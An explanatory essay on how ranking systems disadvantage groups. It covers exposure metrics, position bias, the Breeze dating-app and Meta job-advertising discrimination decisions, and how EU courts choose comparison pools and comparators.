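# Who counts as the disadvantaged group when a ranking system treats groups differently

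## What must be settled before a ranking can be said to disadvantage anyone?

A ranking system is software that puts people, goods or messages in order and so determines what someone sees first. Job sites rank applicants for employers, online shops rank sellers' products, and dating apps rank profiles. The person or firm whose profile, product or message is listed is the ranked party, and the person who looks at the list is the viewer. In law, computer science and philosophy alike, a claim such as "this ranking disadvantages women" is incomplete until its author specifies which women, compared with whom, and what they have less of. People who specify these things differently can look at the same list and name different groups as the disadvantaged one.

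### How a ranking system orders people

*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) describes a system used at Jobindex, a recruitment agency that runs Denmark's largest job portal. When a company wants to fill a post, a model compares the text of the job advertisement with that of each CV in a database of more than 160,000 and predicts a matching score. The agency's recruiters see the highest-scoring CVs before they begin their own search, then contact the people they have shortlisted and encourage them to apply. Large platforms add more stages. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), several programs first gather possible candidates, and filters remove those who are unavailable or whom a policy excludes. A series of models, each needing more computation than the last, then ranks fewer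 and fewer candidates.

The score estimates relevance, meaning how well a ranked party suits the viewer. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), a relevance of 0.77 means that 77 percent of the employers who make a given search find the applicant relevant. Ranking systems traditionally sort from the highest score to the lowest because, under a broad range of measures, this produces the list most useful to the viewer. This rule is known as the Probability Ranking Principle.

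Many fairness measures treat relevance as a proxy for merit. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) points out that this merit, or "worthiness", is usually left undefined. Relevance counts employers' reactions whatever their cause, so if some employers dislike hiring women, women's relevance falls. Relevance is also hard to measure, because clicks are plentiful but weak evidence of a good match, while hires are better evidence but scarce and slow to arrive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that someone who does not apply for a job may be unsuitable, uninterested or pessimistic, or may never have seen the advertisement.

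### Position bias

Viewers look at some places in a list more than others. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the position bias of a place as the share of viewers who examine the item there. Researchers measure it with eye-tracking cameras, or estimate it by swapping items and observing how clicks change.

For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions with Google and recorded the eye movements of 29 of them. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, and much less at those below the sixth or seventh, which most had to scroll to see. Yet they clicked the first result far more often than the second, perhaps because the first was better.

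In a second round, Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the top two results for some students and asked independent judges which abstract was more relevant. In the swapped lists, when the judges preferred the lower result, students still clicked only the upper one 10 times and only the lower one 7 times. When the judges preferred the upper result, the counts were 15 and 1. Relevance affected clicks, but so did order, which the researchers attributed to trust in the search engine. The second round had only 22 participants. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found that this trust had weakened but not disappeared.

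Labour markets show similar patterns. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) finds that the average buyer on the gig-work platform it studied considers only 18 workers before deciding, and that early applicants are the most likely to be among them. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that users of a platform for one-off shifts are about 10 percentage points less likely to mark a listing as a favourite when it is in sixteenth place than when it is in first. That figure is only suggestive, because the listings were not in random order and better ones may have ranked higher.

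*Order Effects and Teacher Labor Supply* (Ajzenman, Elacqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationwide trial in Ecuador that compared two versions of the site where teachers apply for posts. One version listed hard-to-staff schools first, and the other listed schools alphabetically. Teachers who saw the hard-to-staff schools first were more likely to apply to them. Language models that choose from a list of candidates also favour some positions over others, according to *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026).

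### Computing exposure

Exposure is the attention a ranked party can expect from its position in the list. Researchers commonly compute it by giving each position a weight of 1/log2(1 + rank), a formula borrowed from discounted cumulative gain, a measure of search quality.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

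The curve is steep at the top and nearly flat further down. Moving from second place to first adds 0.37 to the weight, while moving from eighth to seventh adds about 0.02. The curve is a convention, and real viewers may not follow it. The Cornell students looked at the first two results almost equally, but the curve gives them weights of 1.00 and 0.63. For a recruiter who reads the first five CVs and stops, the first five places should each have a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

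Some systems vary the order from one viewer to the next. A person's exposure is then the sum, over all places, of each place's weight multiplied by the person's probability of appearing there. An applicant who comes first half the time and fourth half the time has an exposure of 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.72. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) gives the usual definition of a group's exposure as the average exposure of its members.

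Singh and Joachims illustrate the consequences with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorted by relevance, the men take the first three places. Their average exposure is (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50)/3, or 0.71, and the women's is (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36)/3, or 0.39. An average difference of 0.03 in relevance becomes a difference of 0.32 in exposure. (Singh and Joachims put the women's shortfall at 30 percent, which is close to the difference between the averages, but the shortfall is 45 percent of the men's exposure.) They add in a footnote that the men's small lead in relevance might itself come from bias among 3 percent of employers. These figures don't determine whether the groups should have equal average exposure or exposure in proportion to merit.

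The shape of the curve can also determine which group is worse off. In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) print a list of ten people ordered by income, with women in places 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 and men in the rest. The women's average rank is 6.6 and the men's is 4.4, and only one of the top four is a woman. By both measures the women are worse placed. But the logarithmic curve gives first place so much weight that the women's average exposure is 0.46, slightly above the men's 0.45.

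### Why a ranking differs from a yes-or-no decision

Much of the research on algorithmic fairness developed around decisions such as whether to grant a loan. A lender with enough money can approve everyone who qualifies, so one applicant's success need not reduce another's chances. In a ranking, however, only one item can be first, as *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) observes, and *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) calls a high position "a constrained resource". Success in a ranking is also a matter of degree, since a place in the top five is at least as good as one in the top ten, and how high an item must be to succeed depends on how far the viewer reads. Fairness tests designed for yes-or-no decisions therefore carry over only imperfectly to shortlists, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes of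 software for handling job applications.

If the third and fourth of the six software applicants swap places, the woman who moves up gains 0.07 of exposure and the man who moves down loses 0.07. The women's average rises from 0.39 to 0.41 and the men's falls from 0.71 to 0.69. The total for all six is 3.30 in any order, so one applicant can gain exposure only if another loses it. This follows from the assumption that a platform has a limited amount of exposure to give out, which *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) identifies as the premise of exposure-based fairness. The assumption is not exactly true. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of Google's results, students scanned more of them than usual.

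In a real labour market, a higher place in an employer's list of applications nonetheless raised, by itself, an applicant's chance of getting the job by 32.5 percent. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 106,788 employers on a platform where freelancers could bid for one of the top three places. Some employers saw the winning bidders at the top, with no sign that they had paid. Others saw the ordinary order, as if nobody had bid. The researchers compared how bidders fared with the two groups, which separated the effect of rank from the fact that stronger applicants tended to bid. Employers made no more hires in total, and applicants who had not bought a place became slightly less likely to get work.

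If someone loses under every possible order, pointing to a loser is not enough to show that a ranking is discriminatory.

### The choices behind a claim of disadvantage

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) reserves "bias" for a systematic departure from some target and "fairness" for the moral, legal or ethical judgement about that departure. The distinction is helpful, but even the factual claim that a ranking is biased depends on several decisions by the analyst.

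One question to settle is whose interests count. At Jobindex, recruiters see the list, job seekers appear in it, companies pay for the service, and the agency has interests of its own. Suppose a list for an accountant's post omits the best candidates over 55. Those candidates lose a chance of work, and the company that paid for the search gets a weaker field. Kaya and Bogers want designers to consider all these parties, but they don't treat the harms as equal, since losing a job opportunity is usually worse than getting a disappointing shortlist. The parties' interests can also conflict. For example, a system that sends many applicants to one popular vacancy may collect more clicks while burdening the employer and reducing each applicant's chance. Applicants can also be the ones who pay, as they did for their rank on the freelancing platform.

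The analyst must also choose the characteristic that defines the groups. A firm might check its shortlists for differences between men and women, find none, and never notice that applicants over 55 are always on the last page. In a survey of 246 job seekers by Kaya and Bogers, 74 reported discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and they suspected age far more often than any other cause, with gender next. These are suspicions from members of one agency's panel, so they do not establish how common age discrimination is, but they do suggest that a check on gender alone would miss what many applicants complain of. Yang and Stoyanovich deliberately simplify by examining one characteristic at a time, with two groups, which leaves out subgroups such as older women. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari,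 2026) describes the common practice of labelling one group privileged and the other unprivileged according to historical patterns of advantage.

The pool, meaning the whole set of people who enter the comparison, must also be settled. A standard test compares a group's share of the top places with its share of the underlying population or dataset, and the population and the dataset can be very different. For example, a warehouse's ranking system might put four women among the top ten applicants. If women are 50 percent of the town's residents, they are one place short of their share of that pool. If they are 30 percent of all applicants, they have one place more than their share, and if they are 40 percent of applicants with the required licence, they have exactly their share. Within any pool, the analyst also needs a comparator group, the people against whom the supposedly disadvantaged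 group is measured. A 58-year-old nurse may rank well below applicants in their thirties but level with those of 50. Courts have their own rules for choosing pools and comparators.

The last decision is how to measure harm. One option is exposure. Another is the outcome, meaning what follows from being seen, such as a click, an interview or a job. The broadest is welfare, or how much better or worse off a person is overall. For example, a nurse might be second in a hospital's list of candidates. The manager reads her CV but rejects her because of a career gap, and she takes a better job that another hospital had already offered her. She did well in exposure and badly in outcome, and her welfare hardly changed.

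### Equality of what?

This last choice is a version of an older question in philosophy: if people ought to be equal, what should they be equal in? The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen asked this in his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), and tested several answers on the case of a disabled man who gets less satisfaction than other people from any given income.

A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of satisfaction, may give the disabled man less money than others, because an extra pound produces more satisfaction elsewhere. Someone who wants to equalise total satisfaction will give him more, but has no reason to if he has a cheerful temperament and is as content as anyone despite his disability. The philosopher John Rawls proposed to compare people by their "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which every rational person is presumed to want.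 On that measure, his disability entitles him to neither more nor less. Sen concluded that all these accounts leave out what a person is able to do, such as move about, eat adequately and take part in the life of the community. He called these abilities basic capabilities. People with equal goods can have unequal capabilities, because they differ in health, location, working conditions and much else, and so need different amounts to do the same things.

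Exposure resembles a primary good in that it is useful to nearly everyone in a list but worth more to some than to others. Patro and colleagues describe a gap between exposure and the benefit that ranked parties get from it. A job candidate gains nothing from being ranked first if the employer sees them only after filling the vacancy, and gains little if the employer is determined to reject them.

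Welfare may not always be the right measure. If welfare means satisfaction, a worker who has learned to expect little may count as having lost nothing. An employer's pleasure in not having to see certain applicants would also count in favour of hiding them, a problem similar to one Sen quotes from Rawls. Sen also points out that a woman may demand the same pay as the men beside her because she does the same work, whether or not lower pay would leave her worse off than they are. Similarly, a woman ranked below an equally suitable man because of her sex has a complaint even if she would have turned the job down.

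These choices affect one another because each measure of harm applies only to some people. An analyst who measures exposure within a list of applicants has already excluded anyone the job advertisement never reached. Switching from the applicants' interests to the employers' also means comparing different groups and measuring a different loss.

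## Is the injured party the person ranked, the person shown the ranking, or someone else?

The same ranking can harm the people it lists, the people who read it, the people who pay for it, and people in none of these groups. An investigator who considers only one group will collect data on that group and may miss harm to the others.

Suppose an online shop ranks its power drills and the customer reviews under each one, and the system places women's reviews lower than men's. Several women have written that the best-selling drill is too thick for a small hand. Those reviewers lose influence. Shoppers with small hands, many of them women, buy a drill they can't hold properly. A rival manufacturer with a slimmer drill loses sales, and may also have paid for an advertisement that the system showed to the wrong people.

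| Position | Possible harm | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Fewer people read her opinion | The place of each review, by the reviewer's sex |
| Shopper (viewer) | She buys an unsuitable drill | What each shopper saw, bought and returned |
| Manufacturer (ranked party) | Its drill sells less | The place and sales of each drill |
| Advertiser (payer) | Its money buys a poor audience | Who saw the advertisement |

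Reviewers are easy to overlook because they neither sell nor buy. They are ranked parties in the list of reviews, which the shop puts in order, and third parties in the list of drills, where their ratings help decide which drill comes first. They lose a say in other people's choices, a loss that doesn't appear in the manufacturers' sales figures.

### The Breeze decision

Every member of a dating app is shown other people and ranked for them, so a member could complain about the ranking in either role. In September 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided a case about the Dutch app Breeze, which had itself asked for advice because it suspected its algorithm was discriminating. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes the decision in detail.

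Breeze is a dating app founded in 2020 by graduates of the technical university in Delft, with about 30,000 monthly users. It shows members only a handful of profiles a day. When two members like each other, Breeze charges them for the match and asks them to pick a time and a bar or restaurant, with no chat beforehand. Members who dislike the suggestions can't keep scrolling, as they could on most dating apps, so the algorithm has more influence over whom they meet.

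The algorithm favours profiles with a high "match percentage". An earlier draft of the same study, de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024), *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*, defines this as the likelihood that both people will express interest. The algorithm estimates that likelihood from profile text and members' past likes. It has no access to photographs, and Breeze doesn't ask members about their ethnicity.

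In a survey, some Breeze members said their suggested matches lacked ethnic diversity. The company then checked the app and found that it was probably less likely to show dark-skinned members than light-skinned ones. Thomas Crul, a data analyst at Breeze, wrote that the company suspected the algorithm "reinforces human prejudices", according to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*. Breeze took its suspicion to the Institute, an independent, state-funded body that assesses discrimination complaints and answers companies' questions about their own practices. The Institute's decisions resemble court judgments but are advisory. Breeze asked whether it could adapt the algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could go in raising dark-skinned members' chances of a match.

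The survey answers were complaints a viewer would make, and they could have come from a light-skinned member who wanted to meet people of other backgrounds. The Institute instead treated the people being ranked as the injured party, specifically members with a dark skin colour or of non-Dutch origin, whose profiles the app showed less often. Even this group's boundaries are uncertain. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius shorten it to "dark-skinned users" or "non-white users", which leaves out a light-skinned member from Poland, whom the Institute's description includes.

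The Institute had to read the Dutch Equal Treatment Act broadly to apply it. The Act forbids businesses to discriminate when they offer goods or services, but anyone can create a profile on Breeze, so the app had not shut anybody out. The Institute reasoned that if an app works sufficiently worse for some people, they have less access to the service. It found indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no information that indicated ethnicity.

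That finding rested on Breeze's assumptions that most members are light-skinned and that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity, which would give dark-skinned members lower match percentages. Because the algorithm favours high match percentages, it would then show dark-skinned members less. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider this plausible and cite American and European research on dating preferences, but they add that only a statistical analysis could establish the disadvantage.

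Imagine an app with 80 light-skinned and 20 dark-skinned members, where sex and orientation play no role. Everyone has a 50 percent chance of liking someone from their own group and a 30 percent chance of liking someone from the other. A match requires both people to like each other, so its probability is 25 percent within a group and 9 percent across groups. Averaged over all possible partners, the match percentage is about 22 for light-skinned members and 12 for dark-skinned ones, as Breeze supposed. But each group's exposure depends heavily on the last step, in which the app fills each member's five daily places.

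| Rule for the five places | Daily showings of each light-skinned member | Daily showings of each dark-skinned member | What members see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average match percentage | 6.25 | 0 | Only light-skinned people |
| Highest match percentage for that viewer | 5 | 5 | Only their own group |
| Same mix as the membership | 5 | 5 | Four light-skinned people and one dark-skinned |

If the app promotes whoever is popular overall, the Institute's conclusion follows. If it tailors the list to each viewer, all profiles get equal exposure, but nobody sees anyone from the other group. The members who complained in the survey would then be right about the lack of diversity, but an audit of exposure would find no inequality. Breeze told the Institute, roughly, that popular members get more attention, but it also called the algorithm a black box whose calculations it didn't fully know.

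### Why correction was not favouritism

Indirect discrimination is lawful in the Netherlands if it has an objective justification, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Breeze offered no justification, and the Institute considered justification irrelevant to the company's questions. The Institute therefore did not decide whether the algorithm had been illegal, but it concluded that Breeze must remove the discriminatory effect.

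De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have had a defence. Finding people suitable partners is plausibly a legitimate aim, and Breeze could probably show that its algorithm produces more matches than random suggestions would. Necessity would be harder to prove, because a court would ask whether another workable algorithm would do less harm to dark-skinned members. Dating companies disclose little about their methods, so that comparison would be difficult.

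The Institute answered Breeze's second question by saying that a correction would not be positive discrimination. Dutch law allows measures that privilege women or ethnic minorities, but only in reasonable proportion to the inequality they address. In 2019 the Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period, and the Institute rejected the policy. It accepted a later version that covered only disciplines where fewer than 35 percent of academics were women. Breeze didn't have to meet this standard, because raising dark-skinned members' chances to offset the algorithm's effect would make their position more equal without privileging them.

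The distinction makes sense, but nobody had supplied a numerical measure of the original disadvantage. Without one, Breeze can't determine when its correction is complete and further help would become a privilege.

### Compared with which users?

Any such measure needs a comparison group. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius ask whether non-white users should be compared with the average white user or with white users of equal popularity. Suppose the app shows the average light-skinned member 60 times a week and the average dark-skinned member 40 times, but light-skinned members who are only as popular as the average dark-skinned member are also shown 40 times. Dark-skinned members then get a third less exposure on average, but no less than light-skinned members of equal popularity. The second comparison has a weakness if dark-skinned members are less popular because of their skin colour, since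 it then treats the effect of prejudice as a reason for showing them less.

They also ask what an app may do with its members' preferences. The Institute accepted that people are free to prefer partners of a certain ethnicity, but held that Breeze may not amplify those preferences. It did not make clear whether Breeze may reproduce them. For example, viewers might like 40 percent of the light-skinned profiles they see and 30 percent of the dark-skinned ones. An app reproduces that difference if it shows the average light-skinned member four times for every three times it shows the average dark-skinned member. It amplifies the difference if the ratio is 4 to 1, and disregards it if it shows both equally often. If reproducing preferences is lawful, an unpopular minority has a weaker claim to exposure than a popular one.

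Reproducing and amplifying are also hard to separate in practice. For Singh and Joachims's six software applicants, sorting by score turned a small gap in relevance into a large gap in exposure. Patro and colleagues point out that the gap can widen further over time, because early clicks and sales raise an item's estimated relevance and so its later rank. A dating app that begins by reproducing its members' preferences could end up amplifying them.

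Less exposure may not be a harm. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine two minorities on a dating app. Members of Minority A typically find a partner after one date and leave, while members of Minority B prefer to date several people first. The app stops showing people who have left, so it shows Minority A less, although neither group seems worse off. To add some numbers, suppose the app shows every active member 50 times a week, and members of A stay for two weeks and members of B for six. A member of A is shown 100 times in total and a member of B 300 times, but both are shown equally often each week they use the app, and the member of A finds a partner sooner.

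Comparing only people with the same level of activity can hide unequal treatment. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that people may use an app less because it has served them badly. If dark-skinned members leave after two weeks without a date, a comparison per active week will make their treatment look equal. An analyst has to know why people left, and can't learn that from counting how often each member was shown.

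Current law doesn't prescribe a method for measuring discrimination in digital systems. The Institute has since commissioned *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study of the uses and limits of quantitative methods for measuring it.

### Job advertisements that some people never see

With job advertising on Facebook, the injured person is the viewer, or someone who would have been one. The platform decides which advertisements come first in each person's feed, so it is ranking employers' advertisements. A woman who never sees a mechanic's vacancy has no position to measure, because she isn't in the ranking. She wouldn't be on the employer's list of applicants either, and she is unlikely to complain, since she doesn't know what she has missed.

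In 2022 and 2023, the British campaign group Global Witness tested the system by placing Facebook advertisements in several countries for real job vacancies from Indeed. It used gender-neutral images and wording and checked the results after about a week. A lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann described the test in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries, men made up 90.9 percent of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6 percent of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

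These figures combine several countries, so they do not measure the Dutch or the French audience alone. They also count who saw the advertisements, not who wanted the jobs or could do them. But a gap this large for neutrally worded advertisements is good evidence that the platform's delivery system sorted people by gender or by something closely linked to it. The employer's instructions are an unlikely cause, because Meta, Facebook's owner, does not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender.

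The findings led Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French organisation Fondation des Femmes to file four complaints with data protection authorities and equality bodies, according to a CNN report republished by the American television station KVIA. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided the equality case that Bureau Clara Wichmann and Global Witness had brought against Meta Platforms Ireland. It held that offering a platform for job advertisements is a service under equal treatment law, and that the research established a presumption of indirect gender discrimination, which Meta had failed to rebut. The Institute also found that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*,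 a statement by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira.

The complainants had also found that some age groups saw the advertisements more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Meta accepted that its algorithm can use data on gender. It argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over the company.

Accounts of the decision differ on which sex was disadvantaged. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius summarise it as a finding of discrimination against women, while the complainants' lawyers describe it as discrimination on the ground of gender. The audience figures fit the lawyers' description better. Women were about 9 percent of the audience for the stereotypically male jobs, and men about 21 percent of the audience for the stereotypically female ones, so each sex missed vacancies that the other saw. To conclude that women lost more overall, an analyst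 would have to compare what the two sets of jobs are worth, for instance in pay, which the figures don't include.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar decision on 10 October 2025. It found that Meta's system indirectly discriminates by treating Facebook users differently because of their gender, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure job advertisements are not discriminatory, and gave Meta three months to act. Meta publicly rejected the ruling in November.

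Little seems to have changed since. Anadolu Ajansı's account, a year after the French ruling, mentions no redesign of the algorithm and no court case in either country. In the United States, where the Justice Department had also sued over housing advertisements, Facebook did stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode after settlements there. It later extended the change to Canada and the EU. These limits apply to advertisers, so an algorithm that learns from clicks can still sort the audience by itself.

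Platforms defend that sorting by saying that advertisers want to reach the people most likely to click. Employers may get more clicks for their money this way, but a garage short of mechanics also loses if women who would have applied never see its vacancy.

### Fairness to both sides of a platform

Research on two-sided, or multi-sided, fairness tries to account for both viewers and ranked parties. Patro and colleagues note that it is newer than research on the ranked parties alone, which is all their review covers. The usual approach is to make the list as useful as possible to viewers while meeting a fairness requirement for the ranked parties. This guarantees the ranked parties a degree of fairness even if it makes the list less useful to viewers.

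De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius expect that if a dating app stops its algorithm from discriminating, users might wait longer for a match, and some might give up and leave. The imaginary app with 100 members gives an idea of how large the loss is and who bears it. When the app promotes whoever is popular overall, a light-skinned viewer can expect 1.25 mutual likes from five profiles, and a dark-skinned viewer 0.45. If the app instead shows profiles in the same mix as the membership, dark-skinned members go from no exposure to equal exposure, and as viewers they can expect 0.61 mutual likes. Light-skinned viewers drop to 1.09, a loss of about 13 percent.

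The app could also equalise exposure by tailoring the list to each viewer. Every member could then expect 1.25 mutual likes, so nobody would lose any, but the app would completely separate its members by skin colour. This would help the ranked members whom the Institute had in mind but not the members who asked for more diversity, so whether it is an improvement depends on which complaint the company set out to address.

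Many computer scientists reply that fair rankings are usually only slightly less useful to viewers. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the typical paper in the field as one that introduces a fairness measure and an algorithm to satisfy it, then shows that the algorithm doesn't lose too much performance. The example of the six software applicants shows why this can be true. If an employer's benefit is the sum of each applicant's relevance multiplied by the exposure weight of their place, the total is 2.58 with the men in the first three places. If half of the employers see the three women first, the two groups have equal average exposure and the average total is 2.57, a loss of about 0.6 percent. The applicants were almost equally suitable, so their order hardly mattered to the employer, although it mattered a great deal to them.

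The reply is weaker when the scores are further apart. If the women's relevance scores were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, employers would lose about 9 percent from the same alternation. Some of that loss might not deserve much sympathy, because relevance scores can reflect employers' dislike of hiring women. An average can also hide a large loss to a few viewers, such as people in a small town who already have few possible partners.

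European discrimination law gives only general guidance on how to weigh these interests. As de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius read it, a slight reduction in discrimination probably wouldn't justify a much worse service for everyone, while ending discrimination entirely would justify a slightly worse one. They see no simple formula for cases in between.

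## How do courts decide which groups to compare?

A claimant has to show that one group fares worse than another before a court can weigh a platform's interests against those of its users. How much she has to compare the groups depends on the kind of discrimination she alleges. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or age. If an employer instructs a ranking system to put women below men, a single applicant can prove her case by producing the instruction.

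Indirect discrimination, the kind at issue in the Breeze case, is harder to prove because the rule looks neutral. Suppose a bank's software moves applicants down the list for each year they have spent out of work. The rule is the same for everyone, but if more women than men have taken career breaks, more women end up near the bottom. One woman's low rank can't show this pattern, so her lawyers need figures for whole groups. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) expect most discrimination by software to be indirect, partly because such systems readily find ordinary facts that stand in for sex or ethnicity.

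### The steps of a claim in EU law

Under the EU's equality directives, the woman would have to show that a harm disproportionately affects a protected group compared with other people in a similar situation. In the bank's case, the harm is a low place in the list, the protected group is women, and the other people are men seeking the same job.

If she succeeds, she has a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to need an answer, and the burden of proof passes to the bank. The bank can argue that the difference has nothing to do with sex. It can also accept the difference and offer an objective justification, for instance that lending rules change so fast that recent experience matters.

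The figures for a comparison are hard to get because applicants can't see where a ranking placed anyone else, whereas employees can see which colleagues win promotion. The European Court of Justice has ruled that employers need not give a claimant other people's personal data, but refusing to disclose relevant information can help to shift the burden of proof to the employer.

The directives also set no rule for composing the groups. Judges choose them case by case, and Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate and mostly desirable. They want developers to give judges consistent statistics, but object to developers settling the legal question themselves by building one definition of fairness into the code.

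### The reach of the contested rule

The closest thing to a general principle comes from *Allonby*, a 2004 decision of the European Court of Justice. Debra Allonby taught part-time at an English college, which ended the contracts of its part-time lecturers and took them back through an agency on worse terms. She wanted to compare her pay with that of a man the college still employed directly. The court rejected the comparison because the college and the agency set pay separately, and no single body was responsible for the difference or able to remove it.

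Her complaint about pensions went better. The teachers' pension scheme admitted only people with a contract of employment. National legislation imposed that condition on teachers across the country, so she could rely on statistics about all of them. Her comparison group therefore depended on which rule she challenged and who had made it.

Courts have matched the geographic area of the comparison to the area the rule covers. According to Wachter and colleagues, the European court rejected figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the rule at issue applied to all of Germany. Figures for Bavaria were acceptable in a case about a law that covered only Bavarian civil servants.

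Online platforms are harder to fit into this scheme. If Amazon advertises a job and software filters the applicants, the rule could be taken to apply to everyone in the world, to the people who applied, or to the people qualified to do the work. An advertiser may also have asked for a narrower audience, which would make the group smaller still. And when one company supplies the same model to thousands of employers who each adjust its settings, a judge must decide whether they all apply the same rule or each applies its own.

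### One shortlist and three pools

A delivery company wants to hire depot managers. Its advertisement could reach 10,000 women and 10,000 men. Of these, 200 women and 800 men apply, and 100 of those women and 200 of those men are qualified. The ranking system shortlists 10 women and 40 men, all of them qualified.

| Pool | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the advertisement could reach | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) | Women are a quarter as likely |
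| Applicants | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | No difference |
| Qualified applicants | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | Women are half as likely |

The shortlist is the same in every row. In the first row, women's low rate could result from how the platform delivered the advertisement, from women's own decisions not to apply, or from the ranking. That row would be a sensible starting point for a complaint about delivery, but it can't separate out the ranking's effect. The second row counts only people the system ranked, and the system looks fair only because 600 unqualified men applied and pulled down the men's success rate. Among qualified people, the men's success rate was twice the women's.

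If courts compare only qualified candidates, someone must decide what counts as a qualification. Suppose the company requires five unbroken years in management, which all 200 men but only 50 of the women have. If everyone on the shortlist meets that condition, the shortlisting rates become 10 of 50 women and 40 of 200 men, or 20 percent each, and the gap disappears. That comparison would be fair if nobody disputed the five-year condition, but if women are challenging it, the company has used the disputed rule to remove the women it harms from the pool.

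### People in a similar situation

A comparator must also be in a comparable situation, and courts have disagreed about what that means. They have had to decide whether therapists and pharmacists do equal work and whether part-time workers are comparable to full-time ones. In some cases, courts have allowed a hypothetical comparator, such as a man whom the employer would have paid more. In others, the European Court of Justice has required a specific and concrete comparison.

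In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish company asked some borrowers for additional identification because of their country of birth. The claimant compared himself with people of Danish ethnicity, but the European court refused to infer ethnicity from country of birth alone and found no ethnic discrimination. The Swedish Labour Court took a broader view in a case about a job that required Swedish. It accepted that the requirement could disadvantage anyone who wasn't Swedish, without identifying one ethnic group, but held that the employer had justified it. A ranking system that marks down foreign degrees might therefore disadvantage no recognised group under the European court's reasoning, but a large, mixed group under the Swedish court's. Someone who combines two characteristics faces a further obstacle, because in *Parris* (2016) the European court required a disadvantage based on at least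 one of them alone.

If an employer compares a woman only with men who have the same relevance score, those men will be right next to her in a list sorted by score. The comparison can't reveal prejudice in the score itself, just as comparing dating-app members of equal popularity can't reveal prejudice in their popularity.

### How large a difference is enough

European courts seldom say exactly how large a disparity must be. They have used phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", and the few numbers that Wachter and colleagues collect are high. In one case it was enough that women made up 80 percent of the people affected, and in two cases about part-time workers they made up around 87 percent. An adviser to the European court thought 60 percent would probably be too little. A smaller disparity may be enough if it has lasted a long time.

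These percentages describe only the people a rule harmed. If women make up 80 percent of a company's workers, it is no surprise that they also make up 80 percent of those affected by a rule. In *Bilka* (1986), a department store that excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme used this point when it replied that women received 81.3 percent of its pensions, although they were only 72 percent of its workforce.

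*Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British law that let employees claim for unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. The European court recommended a better method of comparison, which was to calculate the proportions of men who could and could not satisfy the condition, and compare them with the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the court's "gold standard" and complain that judges, including those in *Seymour-Smith*, often look at only one side of the comparison.

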